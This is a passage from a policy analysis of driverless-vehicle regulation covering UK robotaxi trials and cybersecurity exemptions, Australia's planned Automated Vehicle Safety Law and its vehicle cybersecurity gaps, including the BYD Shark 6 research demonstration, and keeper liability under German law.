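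The draft safety principles will not settle the cybersecurity requirements. The government already took the view in its 2025 call for evidence that cyber resilience did not need its own principle, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In June 2026, the Department for Transport explained that the principles are mainly for deciding whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test, and therefore concern the vehicle and its features. Some respondents had wanted them to also cover the supply chain, outside service providers and software updates. The department considers many of these issues better addressed elsewhere in the framework, and on cybersecurity it referred to its call for evidence.

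This makes sense for the test itself, because an examiner can see on a drive whether a taxi slows down near a school but not whether its encryption keys are safe. The drawback is that ministers later measure the fleet against the principles in their annual report, where a year of successful attacks might hardly feature if none caused dangerous driving.

Cars are also exempt from the security rules for consumer devices such as smart doorbells and connected televisions. These rules ban universal default passwords and require makers to explain how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates. The draft amendment, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2024), exempted products covered by the framework regulation on vehicle type approval. The amendment took effect in February 2025, according to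 *Compliance & Regulations*, an overview by the security vendor Finite State.

The government exempted vehicles from the consumer rules because it considered Regulation 155 better suited to them and more demanding. It was right about the content of the rules, but the exemption came more than a year before Regulation 155 became compulsory for any new model in Great Britain. A kit car seems to fall under neither set of rules today. The consumer rules also give buyers a published end date for security updates, which Regulation 155 does not.

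### Who is on the road

Despite much preparation, no driverless passenger service had started under the pilot scheme by autumn 2026. The trade association techUK (2026) said in July that pilot applications were awaiting TfL's approval and that several of its members were preparing to start in London. It expected self-driving passenger services there before the end of the year, but according to Popa, nobody in London had got past the first stage of the permit process by early September.

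The companies with automated cars in London keep people in them. Waymo was testing 24 cars with human operators in May, according to GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* (2026). Uber and Wayve chose private hire licences for the service they launched in September. TfL had approved up to 15 of their vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

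By keeping a licensed driver in the seat, the two companies could charge fares at once, without a special order, a listing or an examination of their control room against the Cyber Assessment Framework. But with a paid driver in every car, the service cannot show whether driverless taxis would be profitable, or how well a British control room copes with an empty car that gets stuck or comes under attack. On 1 November, EconoTimes reported that the London rides still had licensed drivers on board.

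## Australia: the planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law

Nobody can legally run a regular driverless taxi service in Australia yet. Australian road laws still hold a human driver responsible for every vehicle, so automated vehicles may not go into general use on public roads, and each trial needs permission from the state or territory where it takes place. The federal infrastructure department is developing the Automated Vehicle Safety Law, which would change this, but according to the law firm Astris Law, the law's final form is not settled.

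The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* (2024), a consultation paper written with the department, describes the plan most fully. Ministers had already agreed on the plan's core: a responsible company for every driving system, a general safety duty and a new regulator. The paper's ideas on remote operation, repairs and advertising went beyond that agreement, and the final law may leave some of them out.

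### Why the law is taking so long

Under the Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018, the federal government controls which vehicles enter the Australian market. After that, the six states and two territories register vehicles, license drivers, make the road rules and regulate injury insurance. This works for ordinary cars, whose behaviour depends mostly on a driver the states can punish. With automated cars, eight authorities would each have to keep assessing the same software, and they might disagree. The Commission warned in 2019 that separate approaches could make it needlessly hard for companies to bring their vehicles to Australia.

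| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The Commission and the governments start work on a framework |
| May 2018 | Ministers agree on a purpose-built national law and on one entity that answers for the driving |
| November 2018 | Ministers decide to add safety criteria for driving systems to the existing federal approval of new vehicles |
| June 2020 | Ministers agree on an in-service law with its own regulator and a general safety duty |
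| February 2022 | Ministers choose a federal law, with matching state and territory laws |
| June 2023 | Ministers agree on changes to state road, registration and enforcement laws |
| April to June 2024 | Public consultation on the whole framework |
| November 2025 | Ministers agree on limited deployment from 2027 |

The 2022 decision was for a single federal act rather than a common text that every state and territory would apply as its own law. The National Transport Commission's *The regulatory framework for automated vehicles in Australia* (2021) contains its detailed recommendations. A single act should be easier to keep uniform than eight state and territory versions. But the department then had to adapt the policy to federal law and develop some parts further, which was one reason for the 2024 consultation.

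The federal law will also not be enough by itself, because each state and territory still has to change its own legislation. The federal law will regulate companies and their executives, while the states and territories regulate the people who use automated vehicles or meet them on the road.

Collie reported in *Australian self-driving vehicle regulations due by 2026* that regulators had committed to having the rules in place by 2026. The carmakers' association FCAI (2024), which represents more than 60 brands, called that target "ambitious" because the framework is complex. *Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia* (HSF Kramer, April 2025) still gave 2026 as the expected year.

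The latest official timetable dates from 21 November 2025. The Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting (2025), which brings together federal, state and territory ministers, agreed to allow conditional deployment "in select locations from 2027", with full national readiness "as soon as practical thereafter". Both steps depend on what each state and territory can do by then. The ministers gave no date for full readiness and did not name the locations. Their May 2026 communiqué has no item on automated vehicles (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2026).

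The year 2029 comes from Tesla, which told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that bringing the law forward from 2029 to 2027 would save hundreds of lives and bring more than 10 billion dollars in benefits, Information Age reported. An industry association did the modelling. The estimate is hard to reconcile with an official 2021 forecast that highly or fully automated cars would make up only 2.6% of new passenger vehicles by 2030 and about half by 2046. With so few automated cars, starting two years earlier could hardly save hundreds of lives by 2029, so Tesla's figure is presumably based on much faster sales or includes benefits over a longer period.

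### Driverless taxis in Sydney today

Alphabet is pushing for Australian trials of its Waymo taxis, and *'Like Victorian drivers'* (Mulcrone, 2026) described the country as a key market for Waymo's expansion. A company like this might want to put fifty driverless taxis on the streets of central Sydney now.

Federal vehicle law may not be the main obstacle, because Australia has no standard for automated driving systems. The 2018 Act therefore does not necessarily keep out a car with such a system if the car meets the ordinary standards for things like brakes and lights. The 2024 paper discussed closing this gap by limiting approvals to vehicles without an automated driving system, except in trials. Cars without a steering wheel or pedals are harder to approve, and the department is reviewing the standards to identify such barriers.

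The bigger obstacle is New South Wales road law, which requires a responsible driver. The company therefore has to apply to the state for a trial. The Commission and Austroads, the association of road agencies, publish national guidelines on how to apply and on basic safety, insurance and reporting requirements, and each state adds its own conditions. A state's permission applies only in that state. To take passengers from Queanbeyan in New South Wales to neighbouring Canberra, the company would also have to meet the Australian Capital Territory's requirements.

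A trial of fifty taxis would also be unusually large for Australia. In 2024 the Commission described Australian trials as small, usually with one or a few vehicles, such as a shuttle bus at Sydney Olympic Park. It also asked how to address legal barriers to trials that carry passengers. Tesla now wants permits for tests on public roads in 2027, before the national law is ready.

The company could apply for the limited deployment from 2027 instead, but only if Sydney is among the chosen places and New South Wales has changed its laws in time. It may also meet political resistance from the Transport Workers' Union, which wants human drivers to keep 95% of transport jobs in the early rollout and at least 85% later. The planned law deals with safety and contains no such quota, so the union would have to win one separately.

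Astris Law compares the situation with that of drones, which moved from temporary permissions to a standing Australian framework in May 2026. In its view, the operators who gained most had collected trial evidence that remained useful afterwards. For the taxi company, this means keeping incident records and safety documents in a form a future regulator could use.

### Two approvals before the first sale

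Under the planned law, the taxis will need two federal decisions before they enter the market. The new in-service regulator will certify the company responsible for the driving system, called the Automated Driving System Entity, and the department will approve the vehicle under the 2018 Act. The department will issue the approval only to the certified entity, so that every driving system on the market has a company responsible for it.

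The vehicle must meet the standards for conventional cars and a new standard for the driving system. Australia will adopt the new standard from the UN ADS regulation. The Department of Infrastructure's *2024–27 National Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Action Plan* had already anticipated adopting UN standards in general. In 2021 the government consulted on its own draft rule, which combined technical requirements with a company's continuing duties. Those duties are now in the planned law.

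The entity must be a corporation, but not necessarily the one that built the car or wrote the software. For certification, it will have to submit:

- a description of the driving system, its vehicles and its operational design domain
- the system's design life, meaning how long the company intends to support it
- proof that it has enough money and insurance for its duties, now and later
- proof that it can record driving data and pass it to police, insurers and investigators
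- its safety management system
- a protocol that tells police and emergency services how to deal with the vehicle

It must also have a legal presence in Australia, because an Australian regulator can do little about a company that exists only overseas. The 2024 paper offered three options: an Australian company with its centre of operations in the country, any Australian registered company, or a foreign company registered to do business there. In responses recorded by the National Transport Commission, one respondent thought the third option would not make senior managers fully subject to Australian law. Another accepted that a local company could be held to account but expected buyers to bear the cost. A third called any duty to register in Australia "far too restrictive".

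The middle version, an Australian subsidiary, seems the best compromise because it gives the regulator a company it can sanction and still lets the parent write its software abroad. But sanctions would have little effect on a subsidiary with little money of its own, so the financial requirement matters more than where the company is based.

Applicants will need decisions from two regulators under two laws, which could delay them and raise their costs. The 2022 framework would have left both assessments with the regulator for new vehicles. The government moved certification to the in-service regulator because it will have the specialist skills and will deal with the companies for years afterwards. That is a good reason, but the promised "streamlined processes" between the two offices will have to work in practice, especially because Australia is a small market where manufacturers can easily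 postpone a launch.

### The general safety duty

Once certified, the entity must ensure the safe operation of its driving system "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty covers the system's whole design life and every aspect of its operation, including when a Level 3 car returns control to a person. The entity cannot transfer the duty to a supplier, although a supplier may have duties of its own.

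"Reasonably practicable" means that the company must weigh how likely a risk is and how much harm it could do against the cost of removing it. The Commission intends this as a high standard. Suppose low winter sun blinds the taxis' cameras on some streets. If a software update or a different route at that hour would solve the problem cheaply, the company breaches its duty by doing nothing. If the only remedy for a very remote risk is to redesign the whole car, the company may be entitled to accept the risk.

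The law would add specific duties, which do not limit the general one. Among other things, the entity would have to:

- keep its safety management system and emergency protocol up to date
- keep the system in line with vehicle standards, including later ones that matter for safety
- make sure the system obeys traffic law and directions from police and first responders
- stop the system from operating if it knows that it is unsafe, or if a safety-critical update has failed
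- train users and others who deal with the system
- make efforts to keep outsiders from interfering with it

The duty to follow later standards is demanding, because ordinary cars mostly have to meet only the rules that applied when they were new. The duty to comply with traffic law is also stricter than most of the others, which apply only as far as is reasonably practicable. Its only exception is for hazards and emergencies that make strict compliance impossible. Read literally, it puts a company in breach if one of its taxis stops with one wheel over a line, so the regulator will have to decide which of these breaches to act on.

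The entity would have to tell the regulator about safety problems that may affect other vehicles, significant incidents and traffic offences, attempts to interfere with the system, and voluntary recalls. Its executives would have a personal duty of due diligence, which would require them to learn about automated vehicle safety, provide the necessary staff and money, and make sure that the company receives incident reports and acts on them. An executive who cut the incident team to save money could therefore breach this duty even if nobody lied to the regulator. The British offences for managers, by contrast, concern false or withheld safety information.

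### Why a duty and not a rulebook

The Commission prefers a broad duty because it lets companies with different technology and businesses choose the methods that suit them. A detailed rulebook would also have to cover vehicles that nobody yet sells in Australia. If detailed rules prove necessary, the government can put them in legislative instruments, which are quicker to change than an act of parliament. Australia's rail, heavy vehicle and commercial boating laws already spread safety duties among everyone who influences safety.

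The consultation drew 63 submissions, and the National Transport Commission has published its final report on them. The FCAI welcomed the work on a framework meant to keep motorists safe and give the industry regulatory certainty. Tesla (2024) considered the certification requirements sensible but had some reservations.

A company under such a duty cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough. If an automated taxi hits a cyclist at dusk, the regulator will consider with hindsight whether a better sensor was practicable. A fixed rule on detection range would give the company more certainty and make a breach easier for the regulator to prove. The Commission proposes official guidance to reduce this uncertainty, but the guidance will not be binding, so following it will help a company defend itself without guaranteeing that it has met the duty.

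The duty also concerns what the company could reasonably have done, not how the vehicle compares with a human driver. Under the duty alone, a system that drove worse than a careful person might comply if nothing practicable would improve it. The separate vehicle standard will address this by bringing in the UN benchmark of the competent and careful driver. The duty therefore depends on that standard, and the standard depends on examiners who can judge a safety case. The broad duty still seems right for a technology that changes this quickly. The alternative would be a list of technical limits, which Australian officials had little experience in setting.

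### The regulator and the register

The new regulator will certify companies, audit them, investigate incidents, publish guidance and do research. It can monitor a company without suspecting a breach. If it does suspect one, it can investigate, issue formal warnings, improvement notices and infringement notices, and seek injunctions. The Commission doubts that the traffic fines used for drivers would deter a large company or make it look for a fault in its software.

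The strongest sanction would be to suspend or cancel the certification, after which the company would have to switch off the affected driving systems. The company would have 28 days to contest the decision, but if there is an imminent or serious danger, the regulator could suspend the certification immediately for up to six weeks. It could not cancel a certification immediately. Only the minister could order a compulsory recall.

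A public register would show the company responsible for each driving system, along with the system's design life, operational design domain, parts and authorised repairers. A buyer of a used car could use it to look up how many years of support remain.

The length of support matters because the driving system must be off when nobody supports it. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to watch for cyberattacks as long as any car of the type is running. In Australia, however, the company would choose the design life of its driving system, and could choose a short one. The register would at least make short support visible, and buyers might pay less for such a car.

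If a company wants to stop supporting a system earlier, it can hand the system to another certified entity or give up its certification once the regulator accepts its arrangements. Neither route helps much if the company has gone bankrupt and its engineers have left. In that case, the state offence of using a system that the company or the regulator has switched off would protect other road users, but the owner would lose the feature. The consultation asked what could be done for these owners.

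### Updates, repairs and systems added later

The entity could make minor changes, such as bug fixes, without authorisation, but the regulator would have to authorise significant ones. The paper defines significant changes as those that alter how or when the system performs the driving task, such as a larger operational design domain, a different level of automation, a longer design life or new components.

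An update that enlarges the operating domain is easy to recognise, but it is harder to judge which changes to how the car drives are significant, because almost any useful software update changes this, if only by making the car brake a little earlier. The government plans to list the significant changes in a legislative instrument. That list will determine whether Australia's rule is closer to the strict German rule on changes or to the more lenient UN one.

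The paper proposed that only people authorised by the entity may repair the driving system. A badly aligned camera can make a car unsafe, so the entity has a legitimate interest in who does the work. But it could also use this power to shut out independent garages and charge more. The paper therefore suggested that the entity could refuse a garage only for listed reasons, such as missing training, and would have to share repair information. Repairers might also get a safety duty, because otherwise neither the entity's duty nor the offence of interfering with a system without authorisation would cover a careless but authorised mechanic.

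The rules on systems fitted after sale would apply both when a garage adds sensors to an old vehicle and when a maker uses software to switch on a driving system in a car sold with all the hardware. Tesla, for example, would need certification before turning its supervised system into an unsupervised one on cars that Australians already own. The system would have to meet the same standard as one in a new car without compromising the vehicle's other approvals. The regulator might also limit the age or mileage of eligible cars, because worn brakes and steering affect automated systems as well as human drivers. Anyone who installed a system without a certified entity responsible for it would commit an offence.

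The paper also suggested an offence of misleading marketing that would restrict the use of terms such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for vehicles without an automated driving system. The idea came from the British bill, which has since become law.

### Who answers for remote staff

In 2022 the plan was for the new law to regulate remote driving in general. By 2024 the department wanted to cover it only where it helps a driving system, for example when staff guide a stuck taxi past an obstacle or move it off the road after a crash. The law would not cover remotely driving a car that has no driving system. Nor would it cover remotely driving an automated car from one approved area to another, even though the employee might use the same desk and link as when helping the driving system.

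Under the paper's preferred model, the entity is responsible for the safety of this remote work even if it hires another firm to do it. The alternative is a separately certified company that runs the control room. This would suit a taxi firm that buys cars from several makers, but it would add a second certification and a second safety management system that has to match the first. The Commission sensibly suggested leaving this option for a later review if early services do not need it.

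Remote operators might also have a duty to take care and follow the entity's reasonable directions. This seems fair if the duty is limited. An operator watching too many taxis on a bad connection should not take the blame for the company's staffing.

The government also considered requiring control rooms to be in Australia. Long connections are less reliable, operators abroad may not know Australian roads, and Australian inspectors have few powers overseas. The last reason is the strongest, since a company could address the first two problems with a limit on connection delay and operator training. Germany already requires remote drivers to work in the country.

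### What the states have to change

The Department of Infrastructure's *2024 Annual Progress Report* lists state road traffic laws, vehicle registration systems and on-road enforcement among the things that must change. For Level 3 cars, ministers settled the main points in June 2023. The person in the driving seat must hold a licence, stay in the seat, be sober and respond to a request to take over as soon as it is safe. They do not have to watch the road, but may not do anything that would stop them from taking over. They also have the driver's other duties, such as checking that children wear seat belts and exchanging details after a crash.

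Police can already direct drivers, but they also need powers over automated vehicles. The states have agreed that officers should be able to direct a driving system or the company responsible for it, and to disable a vehicle that is blocking or endangering traffic. Police will also get access to some of the vehicle's data.

The hardest open question in the 2024 paper was who may travel alone in a Level 4 car that still has a steering wheel. The system never needs the occupant to take over for safety, but the occupant might do so anyway, or be stranded at the edge of the car's operating domain. One option was to require a licensed, sober person in the driving seat. This would keep drunk passengers from taking over, but it would also keep them from using the car as an alternative to drink-driving.

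It would be worse for people who cannot get a licence. Vision Australia (2025), an organisation for blind and low-vision people, described how automated vehicles could benefit them and warned of the risks if the rules ignore their needs. A milder option in the paper would let an unlicensed or drunk person travel alone as long as they stay out of the driving seat. This is the better rule because it deals with the danger, a person at the controls who should not be there, and the existing offences still apply to anyone who takes the wheel. If the controls are locked away or missing, the paper proposed no licence or alcohol requirement.

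### The same taxis after the law commences

The Sydney company could then apply for a permanent service. If it both develops the driving system and runs the taxis, it would set up an Australian subsidiary, obtain certification as the responsible entity, and get federal approval for the vehicles. It would register and insure them in New South Wales, where compulsory injury insurance will continue to cover people hurt in crashes. If it locked the steering wheels behind a barrier, it could carry people without a licence and people who have been drinking.

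A company that provides a taxi service with its own automated cars also has to comply with the state's passenger transport law. If it only sold the cars to a taxi firm, ministers have agreed that it would have no extra duties under that law for how the driving system performs. The taxi firm would still have to meet the passenger rules. The company would not need new certification to use the same driving system in a second city, but it would have to deal with that state's registration and passenger laws, and with the regulator if the original operational design domain did not include the city.

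If an automated taxi drove past a worker holding a stop sign at roadworks, police would report the offence to the company and the regulator, but nobody would receive a ticket as a driver would. The regulator would want to know whether the taxi had misread one badly lit sign or whether all fifty taxis in the fleet would do the same. James Ward, a motoring journalist quoted by Mulcrone, said that automated vehicles fail to account for roadworks.

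If all the taxis would fail to recognise hand-held signs, the company has to stop using the system at sites with such signs, or altogether, as soon as it knows that the system is unsafe. If the company plays down the problem and the danger is serious, the regulator can suspend the system's certification for up to six weeks, and every vehicle with that system has to stop, including any in Melbourne or Brisbane. Fixing the fault may also need permission. New software that lets the taxis recognise hand-held signs changes how they drive, so under the proposed definition it could be a significant modification rather than a bug fix. The paper mentions no faster procedure for urgent safety repairs, and the government should add one before the law commences.

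## Australia: vehicle cybersecurity before the new law

As of December 2026, a company can sell a new car in Australia without showing the government how it protects the car from hackers. New vehicles must meet the Australian Design Rules, the national standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. These contain no specific cybersecurity requirements, according to *Secure and connected vehicles*, an August 2026 policy paper from the motoring organisation NRMA. The rules allow manufacturers to meet the international standards on cybersecurity and software updates but do not require them to.

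### Two new design rules and a condition

By 2024, the federal infrastructure department had begun work to align Australian rules with UN Regulations 155 and 156, the National Transport Commission reported. The department started consulting industry in April 2026. Each regulation would become a new design rule, according to *Cyber Security ADR Consultation Begins*, a notice from HVIA, the heavy vehicle industry's association.

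Design rules cover only how a company designs and builds a vehicle, but much of both UN regulations concerns the manufacturer's processes. The Department of Infrastructure's *Questions answered during RVSA industry webinar 42* (2026) therefore proposes a second change, to the Road Vehicle Standards Rules. A manufacturer would have to run management systems for both cybersecurity and software updates as a condition of its approval.

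The condition matters because a manufacturer's duties under the design rules generally end when it sells the vehicle, and researchers may find a flaw ten years later. The sanction for breaching it is loss of the approval, which stops a company from supplying new vehicles. That is little threat to a company that has already left the Australian market.

The department has not set a date for any of this. Startup Daily's *Australians will have to wait until 2027* (2025) reports that the 2024–27 action plan for connected and automated vehicles commits the government to finalising technical and cybersecurity standards for self-driving cars by 2027. The plan also covers a security system to prevent forgery of the wireless messages that vehicles will send each other, such as warnings of a crash ahead.

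In HVIA's *Cyber Security Member Submission May 2026* (2026), truck makers support the UN rules but ask for three to four years' notice. If the department finished the rules in 2027, they would take effect in 2030 or 2031. HVIA argues that European manufacturers had six years, from 2020 to July 2026, but this overstates the time they had because the EU's main deadlines for Regulation 155 had passed by July 2024. Its stronger argument is that North American brands, which made up 31.3% of new heavy trucks in Australia in 2025, cannot simply reuse a parent company's certificate because their home countries have not adopted the UN rules.

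HVIA also asks who would do the audits. At present the department checks applications within 30 to 60 days, audits companies only at the level of their systems and rarely reads test reports in detail. This may be enough for a brake test, but Regulation 155 requires an examiner to judge whether defences are adequate. Accepting European certificates would be the cheapest solution, but Australia would then depend on how strict the foreign authority was, and a truck designed in Australia might not have one of these certificates.

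Some HVIA members fear that an external audit could cost a manufacturer more than A$500,000. The figure seems to come from a telematics supplier's experience with ISO 27001, a general information security standard, so it is only a rough guide. Members also worry that a hacker could use the audit file to work out how to attack the vehicle. They may be underestimating the cost of long-term support, because the submission assumes that Regulation 155 requires support for ten years after production ends, but the manufacturer's duty to monitor its vehicles lasts until none of the type is still running.

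### What the general laws cover

The department's other option was to use the Cyber Security Act 2024, Australia's general cybersecurity law. HVIA's members opposed this, and so does the NRMA, which wants a separate instrument for vehicles.

The Act would need changes before it could cover road vehicles. Its rules for smart devices, made in March 2025, ban weak default passwords and require manufacturers to publish how to report a security problem. Mallesons' *CISC is consulting on rules to be made* explains that the draft rules excluded road vehicles, and according to the NRMA the regime does not cover vehicle components either. Britain made a similar exemption but has since made Regulation 155 compulsory for new models.

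While preparing the rules, the Department of Home Affairs (2025) asked which companies in the supply chain, from software developers to importers, should carry the duties. Vehicle regulators will face the same problem, because the company that sells an imported truck may have no control over its software. One HVIA member said dividing responsibility between a parent company and its local branch was "very complicated".

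The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 imposes stricter duties, including reporting cyber incidents, but only on operators of designated assets. In transport, these include major ports and airports, freight networks and public transport systems. A public transport network counts only if it can handle at least five million passenger journeys a month. If each of the fifty driverless taxis in Sydney made thirty trips a day, the fleet would make about 45,000 a month, so the Act would not cover the taxi company. It might cover a shuttle that a large public transport operator ran as part of its network.

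The Privacy Act 1988 applies to carmakers. They may collect only the personal information they reasonably need and must take reasonable steps to secure it. If they send the data overseas, they must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient follows the Australian Privacy Principles. The limit on collection supports cybersecurity indirectly, because it leaves less data for hackers to steal.

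Carmakers seem to fall short of these principles. The NRMA cites a 2024 investigation by the consumer group CHOICE, which found that seven of Australia's ten most popular car brands collected driving data and shared it with other companies. Kia and Hyundai shared voice data with an American AI company. The privacy regulator has opened formal investigations into carmakers, partly to find out whether they collect more data than they need.

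Driverless taxis would make the problem harder because their cameras also record passengers and pedestrians, while carmakers usually give their privacy notices to the owner or main driver. The Privacy Act also protects only personal information, so a company could comply with it and still sell a car whose steering a hacker could take over.

### A flaw in a popular car

Suppose the hatchback with the modem flaw is sold in Australia. A researcher there finds that an attacker could reach the steering over the mobile network, and she tells the manufacturer's Australian subsidiary. No vehicle standard sets a deadline for the company to patch the flaw or requires it to tell the government about it.

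The government's strongest tool is the recall regime under the Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018. A manufacturer can recall cars voluntarily, and the fix may be a software update that owners receive at home. If the manufacturer does not act adequately, the federal infrastructure minister can order a compulsory recall. The Department of Infrastructure publishes the notices on its recall website, *Find out if your vehicle or component has been recalled*.

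*Do 'over the air' updates constitute design changes to vehicles*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox, gives two grounds on which the regime applies to a faulty update: a safety defect and a breach of a design rule. The second does not apply to the hatchback because no design rule covers cybersecurity, so the minister would have to rely on the first. A flaw that lets an outsider steer a car should qualify as a safety defect even if nobody has used it, although the manufacturer could argue that an attack is too difficult to be a real risk.

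If the flaw exposes only the car's location and the microphone in the cabin, a recall is much harder to justify. Other laws then have to do the work:

| What an attacker could do | Who can act | Law | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere with steering or brakes | Federal infrastructure minister | Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018 | Compulsory recall |
| Track the car or listen to people in it | Privacy regulator | Privacy Act 1988 | Investigation and an order to change practices |
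| Disable functions the owner paid for | Owner, or the consumer regulator | Australian Consumer Law | Repair, replacement or refund |

The third route is slow because owners may have to argue their cases one by one. The second, a privacy investigation, can also be too slow. Someone whose former partner is tracking her through her car needs a patch within days, and an investigation can take much longer.

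A manufacturer can release a patch without anyone's approval. If the patch creates a new safety defect, the recall regime applies only after the faulty software has reached the cars. Hall & Wilcox points out that nobody checks whether an updated car is still the one the department approved. Regulation 156 would at least require the manufacturer to check this before sending the update. One truck operator told HVIA that it had trouble almost daily with updates to its electric trucks, and that some updates had stopped the trucks working with their chargers.

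The NRMA wants a national scheme for reporting automotive cyber incidents and mechanisms for recalling vehicles with cybersecurity defects. The recall proposal would help most in the hatchback's case, especially if recalls did not require proof that the flaw could injure someone.

### When the manufacturer is the threat

In September 2026 the ABC's investigative programme *Four Corners* showed security researchers interfering with a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese-made ute. The broadcast turned a technical consultation into a public argument about foreign carmakers.

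Fortify Labs' own account, *BYD Shark 6* (2026), is more careful than the headlines. The researchers' task was to simulate the remote access that a manufacturer already has to its cars and show how someone could abuse it. They bought a 2025 model with all updates installed and used a publicly known technique to get limited access to the head unit, the computer behind the central screen. They needed physical access to the ute to install their software, but after that they could control it remotely. To switch off the lights and start the wipers, they instead connected a small computer to the ute's internal network to imitate a hacked control unit.

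The researchers also removed BYD's SIM card and used their own mobile connection, so they did not access the company's servers. The test showed how much a person can do with limited access to the head unit. Because it did not involve the servers, it did not show that an outsider can break into a Shark 6 remotely or that BYD has misused its access. The vehicle's internal barriers kept the researchers from reaching the cameras, and Fortify Labs gave BYD credit for this.

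BYD said the tester had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). This is a fair reply about the lights and wipers, but most of the demonstration ran on software in the head unit. BYD also promised an over-the-air fix for the head unit flaw, according to *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026).

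The technique requires physical access to the car, but a stalker or an abusive partner may well have the keys. Fortify Labs withheld the technique because such a person could use it to listen to the cabin or follow the car on a map. Fortify Labs also said the same method works on other manufacturers' Android-based units if they are not properly locked down.

Zurvas, a motoring writer, called the programme highly biased because it looked only at Chinese-built electric vehicles. Fortify Labs agrees that buyers should not blindly trust any manufacturer, wherever it is based. Careless security can occur in any brand, but a separate risk is that a manufacturer, perhaps under pressure from its government, uses its own access to do harm.

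The department's proposal deals with the first risk. Regulation 155 relies on the manufacturer to defend its vehicles, so it would require BYD to find and repair flaws like the one in the head unit. It offers little protection against a hostile manufacturer, which could send a harmful update through the proper channel with a valid signature. HVIA made this point four months before the broadcast, arguing that a motivated "bad actor" could easily pass a strict audit. It suggested considering local data storage, vetting of manufacturers and provisions on kill switches.

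Australia has not followed the United States in restricting vehicle technology with links to foreign governments. The NRMA prefers enforceable rules that apply to every vehicle regardless of origin. That is the right approach to ordinary flaws, and it avoids punishing a careful Chinese manufacturer for its nationality. However, both this approach and the government's vehicle cybersecurity proposal leave the second risk largely unaddressed. Independent checks of updates before release might reduce that risk, but they would delay urgent patches.

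In the meantime, buyers have little information about how secure a car is against cyberattacks. Fortify Labs considered a cybersecurity star rating like the one for crash safety, but a newly discovered flaw could suddenly make such a rating wrong. Australia has no established process for reassessing cars and telling buyers the results.

### Security duties under the planned law

The National Transport Commission's proposed safety criteria for automated vehicles included cybersecurity when ministers settled the first plan in 2018. An applicant would have had to explain how it limited the risk of an intrusion. The planned law would instead make security a continuing duty of the Automated Driving System Entity.

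The general safety duty covers more than the specific duties to guard against interference and report it, because a security flaw that could cause a crash is a safety risk. Suppose the Sydney taxi company learns that its control room staff share one password. Separate logins cost almost nothing, so the company would breach the general duty if it didn't introduce them.

Under current plans, adopting Regulations 155 and 156 would not replace these duties. The UN rules bind the vehicle manufacturer, which may be a different company from the entity. If the taxi company fits its own driving system to another firm's cars, the carmaker would need the certified cybersecurity processes, and the taxi company would still be responsible for the driving system. The general duty would also cover staff who help the taxis remotely, whose workplace Regulation 155 does not cover. A UN certificate would be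 good evidence that the entity had taken reasonable steps with the car, but weak evidence that it had done so in the control room.

The two sets of duties would also end at different times. The car's modem may stay connected for years after the driving system's design life ends, and only the UN rules would then require anyone to monitor it.

The National Transport Commission expects the states and territories to make it an offence for outsiders to interfere with automated vehicles. Hackers can already face charges under federal computer crime law, but that law does not make companies improve their defences.

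Ministers want limited deployment of automated vehicles from 2027, possibly before either the planned law or the new design rules take effect. If so, the states would have to include cybersecurity requirements in the conditions for each service. They could adopt the British pilot scheme's requirements for control rooms.

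## Who pays and who is punished after a crash

A driverless taxi turns right at a junction and hits a cyclist riding straight on beside it. She survives with a spinal injury and needs lifelong care. Treatment, care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering come to the equivalent of seven million euros. The taxi belongs to a transport company, which bought it from a carmaker, and a software firm supplied the driving system.

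Suppose an automated taxi hits a woman who did nothing wrong, and at first nobody knows why. The cause could be a broken sensor, a software error or an update that the company never installed. How soon she receives compensation depends largely on whether the law requires her to establish the cause.

### Germany: the keeper pays

Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet), the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper was careful. A cyclist hit by an automated taxi only has to show that the taxi injured her while it was in operation. The taxi company, as keeper, escapes liability if the cause was force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. A software error comes from the vehicle itself, so it does not count as force majeure.

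This rule needed little change for driverless vehicles. Keepers of vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h had always been exempt, an exemption that would have covered many driverless shuttles, so in 2021 Parliament removed it for vehicles in autonomous operation. The government's bill assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of driverless vehicles for the foreseeable future, so in practice the liable keeper will be a company.

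Section 12 limits what the keeper owes without fault, and the limits double when automated driving causes the damage:

| Damage from one crash | Ordinary car | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury, all victims together | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property | €1 million | €2 million |

The cyclist's seven million euros therefore fall within the limit. If an ordinary car had hit her, she would have had to prove that somebody was careless to get the last two million. A careless driver's liability under the Civil Code has no cap, and the higher limit partly makes up for the missing driver. The limit can still be too low: if the taxi had injured two cyclists equally badly, their claims would total fourteen million, and each would get five million under the keeper's no-fault liability.

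To recover more than the limit, she would have to prove fault, for example that the company skipped the daily sensor check. She can demand the stored driving data from the company, which would help her prove it.

German law lets her claim directly from the taxi company's motor insurer. Her health insurer will normally pay the hospital first and then recover the cost from the motor insurer. Since 2021 the compulsory policy has also had to cover the technical supervisor. If the supervisor carelessly approved the manoeuvre in which the taxi hit her, the same insurer pays, so the supervisor does not face a bill of several million euros alone.

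If she had ridden through a red light, a court would reduce her compensation. A child under ten would normally keep the full claim, because the Civil Code does not hold children that young responsible for accidental collisions with motor vehicles.

### Germany: recovering the money from the manufacturer

Once the motor insurer has paid, it can take over the claims that the cyclist and the taxi company have against others. The most promising claim is usually against the carmaker or the software firm, and the rules for suing them are about to change.

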